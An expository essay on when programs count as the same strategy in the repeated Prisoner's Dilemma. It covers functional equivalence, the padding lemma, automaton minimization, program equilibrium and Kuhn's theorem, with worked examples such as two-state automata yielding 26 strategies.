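# Program equivalence and functional equivalence in strategic play

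## Strategies, programs and three kinds of sameness

Two computer programs are functionally equivalent when they give the same output on every input, even if their code differs. Programmers rely on this when they replace slow code with faster code and expect nothing else to change. Functional equivalence also matters in game theory, because a player's strategy (a complete rule for what to do in any situation the game might produce) can be written as a program, and many different programs can carry out the same strategy. Anyone who studies games between programs therefore has to decide when two players count as doing the same thing. Much of the difficulty in deciding this comes from what the players can see of each other.

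### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the work on this subject uses one game, the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, a suspect does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure 100 times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

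Game theorists call silence cooperation (C) and confession defection (D). In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. One action strictly dominates another when it yields more whatever the other player does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation here. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who leaves it drops from 1 to 0, whereas a player who leaves mutual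 cooperation rises from 3 to 4. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector, with the same result.

When the same two players meet for many rounds and each sees the other's move after every round, a defection in one round can lead the other player to defect later. It is then no longer obvious what a self-interested player should do.

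### From histories to programs

A strategy for the repeated game must specify an action for every history a player might observe. The history is the record of all moves that both players have made so far, and it is empty before the opening round. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman writes a strategy as a function σ from histories to actions. Two such functions, one per player, determine every move. Each player applies their function to the empty history to get an opening move. The pair of opening moves becomes the history for round two, each player applies their function to that history, and so on. A player's payoff in the repeated game is the average of their payoffs from each round.

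The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. A game of two rounds has five histories (the empty one and the four possible results of round one), and a strategy picks one of two actions at each, so there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. With three rounds there are 21 histories and 2,097,152 strategies. Neyman remarks that writing down the number for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

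Nobody could list a strategy for a game of that length history by history, but a program can specify what to do after every history in a few lines. A program is a finite text of instructions that takes an input and may return an action. In a game of fixed length, every strategy has at least one program, even if it is only a huge look-up table. In a game that never ends, most strategies have no program, because there are only countably many finite texts but uncountably many functions from histories to actions.

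Nakayama's notation distinguishes a program's text from the function it computes. Every program has a code number, or index, and the program with index x computes the function φₓ. (Nakayama's programs take a number as input. A history is a finite string of moves, so it can be coded as a number too.) The function is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, and doesn't include the steps in between or how long they take. φₓ may have no value for some inputs, because program x runs forever on them. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) similarly distinguish a program's source text from the strategy it denotes, and they point out that several texts can denote one strategy.

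### Two texts for Tit for Tat

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport's entry of that name won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a re-run of the second one, which Tit for Tat won again. The researchers compiled the surviving Fortran entries on modern machines and called the original functions unmodified.

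Here is one program for it, which simply looks up the opponent's last move.

```
program p, input: history h
    if h is empty: return C
    return the opponent's last move in h
```

Here is another. It also counts all the opponent's past defections, and then makes no use of the count.

```
program q, input: history h
    defections := 0
    for each round in h:
        if the opponent defected: defections := defections + 1
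    if h is empty: return C
    return the opponent's last move in h
```

Suppose the opponent has so far played C, D, D, C. Program q counts the two defections and program p does not, but both return C. The two programs return the same move for every other history too. The loop in q must end, because a history has finitely many rounds, and it changes only the variable *defections*, which no later line uses. The rest of q is identical to p, so φₚ and φ_q are the same function. The counting is an example of padding, the addition of instructions that change a program's text but not the function it computes.

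Real programs also contain idle instructions. Axelrod (1993) explains in *TourExec-Doc* that the tournament software gave each entry a value J for the other player's previous choice, with 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and that J was 0 on the first move. Tit for Tat therefore only needs to return J. The surviving Fortran text sets its answer to 0 and then overwrites it with J on the next line, so the first assignment is idle.

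### Same text, same function, same play

Programs p and q are plainly the same in one way and different in another. It helps to separate three relations.

Two programs are textually identical if their texts match symbol for symbol. They are functionally equivalent if, on every possible input, they give the same output or both give none. They show the same play against an opponent if they make the same moves against that opponent, though they might differ against others.

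Two programs with identical text are functionally equivalent if they are deterministic and run on the same kind of machine, because the same instructions applied to the same input must lead to the same result. Two copies of a program might still act differently if they have stored different memories of earlier games. Howard handles this case by counting any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so two such copies no longer have the same text.

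Functional equivalence in turn guarantees the same play against any opponent whose moves depend only on the history. Both programs start from the empty history and make the same opening move. The opponent therefore faces the same history in either match and responds in the same way, so both programs have the same history going into round two. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

The converse of each implication is false. Programs p and q are functionally equivalent but have different text. A program r whose whole text is "return C" shows that two programs can play the same way against one opponent without being functionally equivalent. Against an opponent who always cooperates, p and r both cooperate in every round and average 3. Against an opponent who always defects, they differ from the second round on. Over five rounds, p cooperates once and then defects, for a total of 0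 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while r cooperates in every round and scores 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more troubling example, comparing a strategy that always defects with one that defects unless the other player cooperated at, say, the fifteenth move. Against an unconditional defector, the two produce the same game because the defector never cooperates. Each also forms a Nash equilibrium with unconditional defection. A match can leave a large part of a strategy unused, and someone who watches only that match learns nothing about that part.

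Neyman calls two strategies equivalent if they play the same way against every opponent, not just one. This comes close to functional equivalence but is still weaker. Take a program that plays Tit for Tat with one extra rule: if the history shows that it defected in the first round, it defects forever. It always cooperates in the first round, so no opponent can bring that history about, and it plays the same way as Tit for Tat against everyone. Yet it computes a different function, because that history is a possible input and its output there can differ from Tit for Tat's. In the two-round game, grouping strategies that play alike against every opponent reduces the 32 strategies to 8 classes, because each strategy's own first move is fixed and its second can depend only on the opponent's first move.

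This distinction matters when players can make errors, though it probably makes little difference otherwise. Axelrod's 1993 software allows for an adjustable amount of noise, meaning chance errors in play, and an error can produce a history that the program would never have produced by itself. A person who has the program's text can also run it on any history, reachable or not.

### What the players can see

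So far we have considered the first of two settings, in which each player sees only the other's moves. The opponent could be p, q or a person with a notebook, and the player would still see just a string of Cs and Ds.

The other setting is the program game, in which each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and returns an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that other programs can read and compare. One round is enough for this game because a program can react to its opponent's text without waiting for a move.

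In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) place the program game at one end of a scale, an end they call full transparency. At the other end, a program's input reveals nothing about its opponent, so in a single round the player is in effect choosing C or D. They are mostly interested in the middle of the scale, where a program receives partial information about its opponent.

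A program that never returns an action would leave the game without a result, so the rules must account for this case. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program halts. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default, such as treating a program that fails to halt as having defected.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs, so neither player gains by switching to another program alone. Two programs that both read "return D" are a trivial example. Whatever program a player submits instead, the opponent's program still defects, and the most that player can get is 1. Duclaux and colleagues show more generally that for any Nash equilibrium in plain actions, programs that ignore their input and play those actions form a program equilibrium.

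All three kinds of sameness also carry over, with texts instead of histories as the inputs. Two programs are now functionally equivalent if they return the same action on every opponent's text. Suppose s and t are functionally equivalent programs with different texts, and each plays against an opponent y. They make the same move, because φₛ(y) = φₜ(y). But y plays φ_y(s) against s and φ_y(t) against t, and these moves can differ because s and t are different inputs.

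The payoffs can then differ by a lot. Let s be the single line "return C", and let t be the same line preceded by an instruction that does nothing. Let y return C if it receives exactly the text of s, and D otherwise. Both s and t always cooperate, but against y, s earns 3 and t earns 0. The best-known opponent that discriminates in this way is a self-recognising program, which cooperates exactly when the other program's text is identical to its own.

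The example suggests that players in the program game have reason to care about more than the function their program computes, but it is weak evidence. Program y singles out one text for no reason, and a player might never expect to meet a program like it. How a program produces its moves may also matter when the opponent cannot read it, because somebody may still have to provide the computing resources.

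## How irrelevant computation gives one strategy many programs

Program q counts the opponent's defections but never uses the count. This is one of several ways to write a second program that plays Tit for Tat. Some are easy to spot, but others take mathematics to detect.

### Where the extra texts come from

The fragments below all belong to programs for Tit for Tat. Most of them omit the line for the empty history.

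Computing an unused result, like q's count, leaves a program's function unchanged only if the computation finishes. A program that starts with an endless loop never returns a move, so it computes a different function, even though no later line uses anything from the loop.

Other instructions never run at all.

```
if h has fewer than 0 rounds: return D
```

Anyone can see that this branch is dead. The next one is less obvious.

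```
if a³ + b³ = c³ for some positive whole numbers a, b, c up to the length of h: return D
```

The program checks finitely many triples for each history and never finds a solution, because the equation has none in positive whole numbers (the cubic case of Fermat's Last Theorem). So the program plays Tit for Tat. Someone who didn't know the theorem could run it on thousands of histories and still not be sure that it always does.

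Names and spacing make no difference either, as long as the programmer changes a name everywhere it occurs.

```
return the opponent's last move in h
return    the opponent's last move in past_rounds
```

There is no limit to the number of possible names, so renaming alone already gives Tit for Tat infinitely many texts.

Some programs store a state and update it after each round instead of rereading the history. These states can differ in ways that have no effect on play. Suppose a program starts in state 1 and defects only in state 3.

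```
if the opponent defected: state := 3
otherwise: if state = 1 then state := 2, else state := 1
```

The program cooperates in states 1 and 2. From either state, a defection leads to state 3, and a cooperation leads to a state where the program cooperates again. A programmer could merge the two states without changing any of the program's moves.

Finally, two programs can reach the same answer by different methods, even when neither contains idle instructions. Program p looks up the last round directly, while another program works through the whole history from the beginning.

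```
move := C
for each round in h: move := the opponent's move in that round
return move
```

After 100 rounds it has made 101 assignments, one at the start and one for each round, while p made one look-up, but both return the same move.

These last two programs seem to use different algorithms, while a program with renamed variables seems to use the same one. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise definition can capture this intuition. One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. A version closer to Euclid's text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 42 and 12, the first version needs two divisions and the second needs four subtractions, and both give 6.

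Blass and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether this is one algorithm or two. The answer seems to depend on the machine. On a simple computer that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so any difference between the versions disappears. They also describe chains of small changes that connect two quite different algorithms, where it is hard to say which change produces a different algorithm. If they are right, "same algorithm" can't be added to identical text, functional equivalence and same play as another kind of sameness.

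### The padding lemma

The padding lemma states that every computable function, including Tit for Tat, has infinitely many programs, and that a machine given one of them can keep producing others forever. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states the first part of the lemma for Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer, and gives the many algorithms for the Fibonacci numbers as an example. The lemma also covers functions that have no value on some inputs, so it applies to programs that sometimes run forever.

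To prove this, we can take any program, with index x, and put the following line at the top, where *note* is a name that doesn't occur elsewhere in the program.

```
note := 0
```

Adding an idle line to the program with index x gives a longer program that computes the same function φₓ. Adding more idle lines gives further programs, all different because no two have the same length. (For a Turing machine, one can instead add a state that no rule leads to.) An algorithm can turn the number x back into the program's text, add n idle lines, and turn the result into a number again, so a computable function pad(x, n) gives the index of the program with n extra lines.

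A small defect of this version is that different inputs to the padding function can give the same output. For example, if x′ is program x with one idle line added, then pad(x, 2) and pad(x′, 1) are the same program. *How Much Partiality Is Needed for a Theory of Computability?* (2023) proves a stronger form of the lemma, for the numberings it studies, in which the padding function is one-to-one. In an ordinary programming language, one way to make the function one-to-one is to write its inputs into the idle line.

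```
note := (x, n)
```

Anyone who has the text can now read x and n off the first line, so two different pairs can't produce the same text.

The lemma also does not depend on a particular programming language. Logicians call a numbering of programs acceptable if a machine can translate programs between it and the standard numbering in both directions. *Computability in partial combinatory algebras* (2019) notes that the padding lemma holds for every acceptable numbering. Ordinary general-purpose programming languages all meet this condition.

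In Nakayama's example, a programmer adds n idle instructions to the end of a program, each of which can be either a or b. This gives 2ⁿ different programs that all compute the same function. Two additions give four endings (aa, ab, ba and bb), ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. Nakayama compares the additions to the complexity that living organisms have gained relative to their ancestors, most of it irrelevant to play in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

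A machine can easily recognise programs in this family by checking whether a text consists of the original program followed by only a's and b's. But the family is a small part of all the programs for the function. It excludes programs that use other names, other idle instructions or another method.

### Reducing a finite automaton

Redundancy is much easier to deal with in a finite automaton, a machine that plays a repeated game using a fixed number of states and no other memory. Neyman describes one by its set of states, its initial state, a function that gives the action for each state, and a function that gives the next state from the current state and the opponent's move.

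Automata can make a strategy easier to understand. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) starts from strategies for a three-player game that depend on the last three rounds. Three rounds contain nine moves, so the full table for such a strategy has 2⁹ = 512 entries, and it is hard to see from the table how the strategy reaches its decisions. The paper converts the tables into automata to make this clearer. In the two-player game, a table for Tit for Tat based on the last three rounds would have 2⁶ = 64 entries, although only one of the six moves matters.

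Here is an automaton for Tit for Tat with twice as many states as it needs. It tracks whether the current round is odd or even but never uses this information. It starts in C-odd.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-odd | C | C-even | D-even |
| C-even | C | C-odd | D-odd |
| D-odd | D | C-even | D-even |
| D-even | D | C-odd | D-odd |

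The standard way to reduce the machine goes back to Edward Moore. *A Congruence-based Perspective on Automata Minimization Algorithms* (2019) describes it in two stages. The first removes every state that the machine can never reach. The second, called partition refinement, sorts the remaining states into groups and splits the groups until no further split is necessary. The method is usually presented for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, but it applies directly to strategies if the symbols are the opponent's moves and "accept" means "cooperate".

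The first stage removes no states, because all four are reachable. From C-odd the machine can go to C-even or D-even, and from C-even it can go to D-odd.

The second stage first groups the states by action into {C-odd, C-even} and {D-odd, D-even}. It then checks whether the states in each group lead to the same group after each move by the opponent. If the opponent cooperates, C-odd leads to C-even and C-even leads to C-odd, both in the first group. If the opponent defects, they lead to D-even and D-odd, both in the second. The first group therefore stays together. The two D states also lead to the first group after a cooperation and to the second after a defection, so the second group stays together too. Since neither group has split, the procedure stops.

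Each group now becomes a single state.

| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | D |
| D | D | C | D |

This is Tit for Tat with two states, and it can't do with fewer because it has to be able to play both actions.

A group does split in Tit for Two Tats, which defects only when the opponent has defected in each of the last two rounds. It has state 0 for no recent defection, state 1 for one, and state 2 for two or more. It cooperates in states 0 and 1 and defects in state 2, so the first grouping is {0, 1} and {2}. If the opponent defects, state 0 leads to state 1, which is in the first group, but state 1 leads to state 2, which is in the second. States 0 and 1 must therefore go into separate groups, so all three states remain.

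In general, the first grouping separates states with different actions, the second separates states that can lead to different actions one round later, the third does the same for two rounds later, and so on. If a pass splits nothing, two states in the same group have the same action and move to the same group after any given move by the opponent, so no sequence of opponent moves can tell them apart. The procedure always ends, because each pass except the last adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. *Minimization of Automata* (2010) puts the time for one pass at roughly the number of states times the number of possible inputs, which is two in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A computer can therefore reduce even a large machine quickly. Players have a direct reason to reduce their machines if every state lowers their payoff, as Muhammad and Joseph (2026) assume in *Equilibrium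 Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*.

### What the remaining states represent

The smallest machine for a strategy is unique except for the names of its states. Given two smallest machines for the same strategy, we can pair a state of one with a state of the other whenever the same sequence of moves by the opponent leads to both. If a state in one machine had two partners in the other, play would continue in the same way from both partners, because the machines carry out the same strategy. Those two partners could then be merged, so their machine wouldn't be a smallest one. Every state therefore has exactly one partner, with the same action and matching transitions.

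Two histories can share a state exactly when the strategy continues in the same way after both. A continuation strategy is the rest of a strategy after a given history. Tit for Tat has two, because after any history it either cooperates or defects next, and then copies the opponent's last move from then on. A machine needs at least one state for each continuation strategy, since it can continue in only one way from a given state. One state for each is also enough, because the current continuation strategy and the opponent's next move determine the next continuation strategy.

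For machines that accept or reject strings, this is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. For repeated games, Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define the complexity of a strategy as the number of different strategies it induces in the subgames that follow all possible histories. They observe that this number equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry out the strategy. The measure therefore depends only on the strategy, and idle states in a player's machine do not affect it.

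The exact number of continuation strategies can still depend on which histories count. The earlier program plays Tit for Tat but defects forever if the history shows that it defected in the first round. Kalai and Stanford count every history, including those that the strategy's own moves rule out, which gives four continuation strategies: the original with its extra rule, Tit for Tat starting with C, Tit for Tat starting with D, and permanent defection. Neyman proves a similar result but counts only histories that agree with the strategy's own moves, and treats continuation strategies as the same if they play alike against every opponent, which gives only two. Neyman's version fits the machines described here because they respond only to the opponent's moves.

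No finite automaton can carry out a strategy that has infinitely many continuation strategies. One such strategy is to defect whenever the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. If the opponent has cooperated in all n rounds so far, it takes n + 1 defections to provoke a defection, so the continuation strategy is different for every n. A program can play this strategy in a few lines, but it must be able to count without limit.

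### 64 machines and 26 strategies

The redundancy can be counted exactly for very small machines, such as automata with two states where the first is always the initial state. Each state has one of two actions, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. Each state also needs a next state for each of the opponent's two moves, so there are four transitions. Each transition can lead to either state, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. There are therefore 4 × 16 = 64 machines.

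If both states have the same action, the machine plays that action forever and its transitions are irrelevant. There are 2 × 16 = 32 machines like this.

The other 32 machines have different actions in their two states, but eight of them also play a constant action because both transitions from the first state lead back to it. The two transitions from the second state can each lead to either state, which gives four such machines for each of the two ways of assigning the actions.

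That leaves 24 machines. Each can reach both of its states, and the two states can't merge because their actions differ, so all 24 are smallest machines. Since the initial state is fixed, the states can't be renamed. By the uniqueness result, the 24 machines therefore carry out 24 different strategies.

| Type of machine | Number of machines | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Same action in both states | 32 | Always cooperate, always defect |
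| Different actions, second state unreachable | 8 | The same two |
| Different actions, second state reachable | 24 | 24 others |
| Total | 64 | 26 |

So 40 of the 64 machines compute just two strategies, with 20 machines for each, and no other strategy has more than one.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) arrives at the same 26 strategies by adding the two one-state machines to these 24. In its model, players take turns instead of moving at the same time, and each move has some chance of being the opposite of what the player intended. These errors don't make the unreachable states reachable, because a machine in this model changes state in response to the opponent's move and does not register its own mistakes.

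Removing the duplicates saves time and also changes how likely a random choice is to produce each strategy. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) simulates players who choose among the 26 distinct strategies that one-state and two-state automata can play, and who learn from the results. This gives 26² = 676 possible pairs, compared with 4,096 for all 64 machines. Each strategy starts with the same chance of selection, so permanent defection starts at 1 in 26, or about 4%. If the players had chosen among all 64 machines with equal probability, it would have started at 20 in 64, or about 31%. Zagorsky and colleagues also let mutation introduce all 26 strategies at the same rate, whereas picking machines at random would have heavily favoured the two constant strategies. It is hard to say how much this would have changed either set of results.

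Some simulations have this problem too. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* derives each player's strategy from a genetic code for a finite automaton, and notes that players with different codes can behave identically. The model gave broadly similar results with two kinds of automaton, but there were some subtle differences. These may arise because the same strategy has a different number of codes in each encoding, which would make some strategies easier to reach by mutation in one encoding than in the other.

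### Programs have no computable smallest form

For programs in general, no similar procedure can always find the shortest program that computes the same function as a given program. A shortest program always exists, because only finitely many texts are shorter than any particular text.

To see why, suppose that some program M could do it. Then a machine could test whether a text is as short as possible by checking whether M returns a text of the same length. Let B be a program that goes through all texts of more than a million symbols, shortest first, until it finds one that passes this test. B then runs that text on the input B received. There are infinitely many computable functions but only finitely many texts of up to a million symbols, so some functions need longer programs, and the search must succeed.

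B computes the same function as the text it found. That text has more than a million symbols and is supposed to be the shortest program for its function. But B consists only of M, a few lines for the search, and the number one million, so it is much shorter. (If M is too long for this, we can use a larger number, since writing a large number takes few symbols.) This is a contradiction, so M can't exist.

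The logician Richard Friedberg discovered a way to list the computable functions without repetition. *On approximate decidability of minimal programs* (2014) points out that each function has a single index in a Friedberg numbering, so every program is minimal and padding is impossible. However, no algorithm can translate programs from an ordinary language into this numbering. Such an algorithm would let us test whether two programs are functionally equivalent by translating both and comparing their indices. Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, rules out such a test.

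## Why only the function affects payoffs when players see only moves

If two programs are functionally equivalent and opponents see only moves, the programs earn the same payoff against every opponent. A player could replace program p with program q, the version of Tit for Tat with the unused count, and nobody's payoff would change.

### The proof

Functionally equivalent programs play the same way against any opponent that responds only to the history, which a short induction proves. Let φₓ = φ_y, and let z be such an opponent. Let hₜ be the history before round t when x plays z, and kₜ the history before round t when y plays z.

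Both histories are empty before round 1. If hₜ = kₜ, then φₓ(hₜ) = φ_y(kₜ) and φ_z(hₜ) = φ_z(kₜ), so both matches add the same pair of moves and hₜ₊₁ = kₜ₊₁. By induction, the histories are equal in every round. Each round's payoffs depend only on the pair of moves, so each player's average payoff is the same in both matches.

If x runs forever on some history, so does y, and any rule the game has for this case applies to both in the same round. If z tosses coins, the argument holds for each possible sequence of tosses, so the expected payoffs are equal.

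The result also holds when there are random errors in play, provided that the chance of an error doesn't depend on a program's text. It holds because x and y agree on every history, including those that only an error can produce.

The proof assumes that the opponent's program z receives only the history, so it can't react to the text of x or to the time x takes to move. It also assumes that computation is instant and doesn't reduce payoffs. If each step reduced a player's payoff by 0.01, q would earn less than p even though their moves were identical.

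### What this means for equilibria

Suppose x and w form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and the first player replaces x with a functionally equivalent program y. Since y earns what x earned against w, this player still can't gain by switching. Neither can the other player, because every program earns the same against y as it did against x. So y and w are an equilibrium too. By the padding lemma, there are infinitely many such programs y, so every equilibrium has infinitely many versions that differ only in the programs' text.

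If x is a best response to w, meaning that no program earns more against w, then so is every program functionally equivalent to x. In a strict equilibrium, every switch would lower the payoff of the player who makes it. No equilibrium between programs can be strict, because a player can always switch to a padded copy and earn the same payoff. A population of programs can therefore drift from one text to another.

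The texts also do not matter when a player chooses a program at random. A player who picks p with probability 0.3, q with probability 0.2 and the program "return C" with probability 0.5 is in effect playing Tit for Tat half the time and cooperating unconditionally the other half. An analyst can add up the probabilities of all programs that compute the same function and work with functions alone.

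### The reduced normal form

Game theorists often go further and merge different functions. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, call two strategies of a player strategically equivalent if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the opponents do. The normal form of a game is a table that lists the result of every combination of complete strategies, and the reduced normal form keeps only one strategy from each group of equivalent ones.

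Their example is a short game in which player 1 can stop or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 has the same choice, and if player 2 also continues, player 1 chooses once more. A complete strategy for player 1 names an action at both decision points, which gives four strategies. In two of them player 1 stops immediately, so they differ only in what player 1 would do at a decision point the game can no longer reach. Merging these two leaves three strategies.

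| Player 1 | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ending 1 | Ending 1 |
| Continue, then stop | Ending 2 | Ending 3 |
| Continue, then continue | Ending 2 | Ending 4 |

A stricter method merges strategies only when they always lead to the same course of play. If each player's payoff were the same in endings 3 and 4, the payoff method would also merge the last two rows, although they lead to different endings. This doesn't happen in the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where both methods reduce the 32 strategies to the same 8 classes.

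Harold Kuhn worked out when two strategies lead to the same course of play against every opponent. This happens exactly when the strategies leave the same decision points reachable and choose the same actions there, as Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019) explain in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*. The induction above proves that such strategies lead to the same play, because it only uses histories that actually occur. For the converse, suppose that two strategies disagree after some history that both allow. An opponent who makes the opponent's moves in that history will reach it against either strategy, and will then see the two strategies move differently.

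Merging strategies loses information about the game. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the three-row table is not the full normal form of any game tree. With only three strategies for player 1, two for player 2 and four endings, each player could have just one decision point. If player 1 moved first, two of player 1's three actions would have to end the game, making player 2's choice irrelevant in two rows, but it is irrelevant in only one. If player 2 moved first, one of player 2's actions would have to end the game, making player 1's choice irrelevant in one column, but it matters in both.

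Merging can also hide bad play. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history. Ordinary Nash equilibrium doesn't require this, and Brihaye and Goeminne (2020) note in *On Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Turn-Based Reachability Timed Games* that it may allow irrational behaviour in parts of the game. For example, a program for the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma might defect in round 1, and in round 2 defect unless it cooperated in round 1. It shares a row of the reduced normal form with unconditional defection. Two unconditional defectors form a subgame perfect equilibrium, but this program and an unconditional defector don't, because if the program had cooperated in round 1, it would cooperate again in the last round, where defection earns more. Functionally equivalent programs can't differ like this, since they agree after every history.

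### Kuhn's theorem on random play

Suppose one program tosses a coin before the game and then either always cooperates or always defects, depending on the result. Another tosses a coin in round 1 to choose its move and repeats that move in every later round. No opponent can tell the two programs apart from their play.

The program that tosses before the game uses a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among complete strategies. The other uses a behaviour strategy, which is a separate random choice at each decision point (here, all the choices after round 1 are certain). Kuhn's theorem states that in games with perfect recall, where players always remember what they did and knew at earlier moves, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if, for any fixed strategies of the other players, they give every course of play the same probability,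 as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sets out. So the timing of a program's coin tosses doesn't affect payoffs.

The theorem can fail if a player forgets. Suppose that the program tossing in round 1 has forgotten its own move by round 2, and that its opponent always cooperates. Let a and b be the program's probabilities of cooperating in the two rounds. To match the other program, it must cooperate in both rounds with probability ab = ½ and defect in both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½. These equations imply a + b = 1, which is impossible because ab would then be at most ¼. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation working paper, proved in general that perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient.

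Thompson also observed that mixed strategies can be equivalent in ways that behaviour strategies can't. In the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, one player might choose with equal probability between cooperating twice and cooperating then defecting. Another might choose with equal probability between Tit for Tat and a strategy that cooperates first and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. Both players cooperate in round 1, and in round 2 each cooperates with probability ½ whatever the opponent did. Their moves therefore have the same probabilities against any opponent, although the two mixtures have no function in common.

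### Same play against one opponent

All of these equivalences compare play against every opponent. Programs that play alike against one opponent can play very differently against others. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects forever. Against Tit for Tat, Grim Trigger, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat itself all cooperate in every round. None of them defects first, so none has a defection to respond to.

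Against an opponent that defects in round 1 of 10 and cooperates in the other nine rounds whatever happens, all three strategies cooperate in round 1 and earn 0. Always Cooperate then earns 3 in each of the nine remaining rounds. Tit for Tat defects in round 2, earning 4, then cooperates for eight rounds, earning 3 in each. Grim Trigger defects in all nine remaining rounds and earns 4 in each.

| Strategy | Total against Tit for Tat | Total against the opponent that defects once |
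|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 27 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 28 |
| Grim Trigger | 30 | 36 |

Grim Trigger does best here only because this opponent never retaliates.

### Why conduct that nobody sees still matters

Whether two strategies form an equilibrium depends on what would happen if a player switched, and therefore on how the strategies respond to moves that neither makes when they play each other. In a game of exactly ten rounds, none of the three strategies forms an equilibrium with Tit for Tat, because defecting in the last round raises a player's total from 30 to 31. Neyman notes that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leads to defection in every round. The example therefore uses an infinitely repeated game, with the long-run average as the payoff.

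If one player uses Always Cooperate and the other uses Tit for Tat, both average 3. The second player could average 4 by switching to permanent defection, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

If Tit for Tat plays itself, both players again average 3, and now neither can do better by switching strategies. A player who starts defecting against Tit for Tat earns 4 in the first round, 1 in each further round of defection, and 0 in the round when they return to cooperation. Over these rounds, the player averages at most 2. A player who never returns to cooperation averages 1 in the long run.

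Grim Trigger paired with Tit for Tat is also an equilibrium. A player who defects against Grim Trigger earns 4 once and at most 1 per round after that, and we have just seen that defecting against Tit for Tat doesn't raise a player's payoff either.

All three pairs produce the same endless record of cooperation. Someone with only that record could not tell which pairs were equilibria, because neither player ever carries out the threats that deter defection.

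### Equivalent games with different equilibria

So far we have replaced one player's program and kept the game the same. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, asked whether equilibria survive if we replace the game itself with an equivalent one. In their games, all players choose actions at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the next state. Instead of numerical payoffs, each player has a goal that the course of play either achieves or doesn't.

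Two states are bisimilar if the same facts hold in both and every combination of actions leads from them to states that are also bisimilar. An outside observer can't tell such states apart, and verification software commonly merges them to reduce computation.

Merging can destroy an equilibrium. In the paper's counterexample, players 1 and 2 each choose a or b, and player 3 wants to stop both of them from reaching their goals. If 1 and 2 open with the same letter, player 3 succeeds and the game is effectively over. If they open with different letters, they go to a second round, in which player 3 in effect names one of them and picks a letter. The named player wins only by choosing the other letter, and the unnamed player can't win.

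The original game has two bisimilar states for this extra round. Suppose all three players plan to open with a. If player 1 switches to b, the game enters one of these states, and if player 2 switches, it enters the other. Player 3 can therefore tell which of them switched and name the one who didn't. Neither player 1 nor player 2 gains by switching, so the plan is an equilibrium.

After merging, the extra round has only one state. Player 3's strategy depends on the states the game has visited, so it must now name the same player no matter who switched. The named player can then gain by switching in the opening round and choosing the winning letter. Plans that lead to the extra round are not equilibria either, because player 3 would gain by changing letters if the named player wins, and the named player would gain by changing letters if the named player loses. The merged game therefore has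 no equilibrium without random choices.

Whether equilibria survive depends on what the players' strategies can take as input.

| What a strategy can depend on | Do equilibria survive? |
|---|---|
| All actions so far | Yes |
| All states so far | Not in general |
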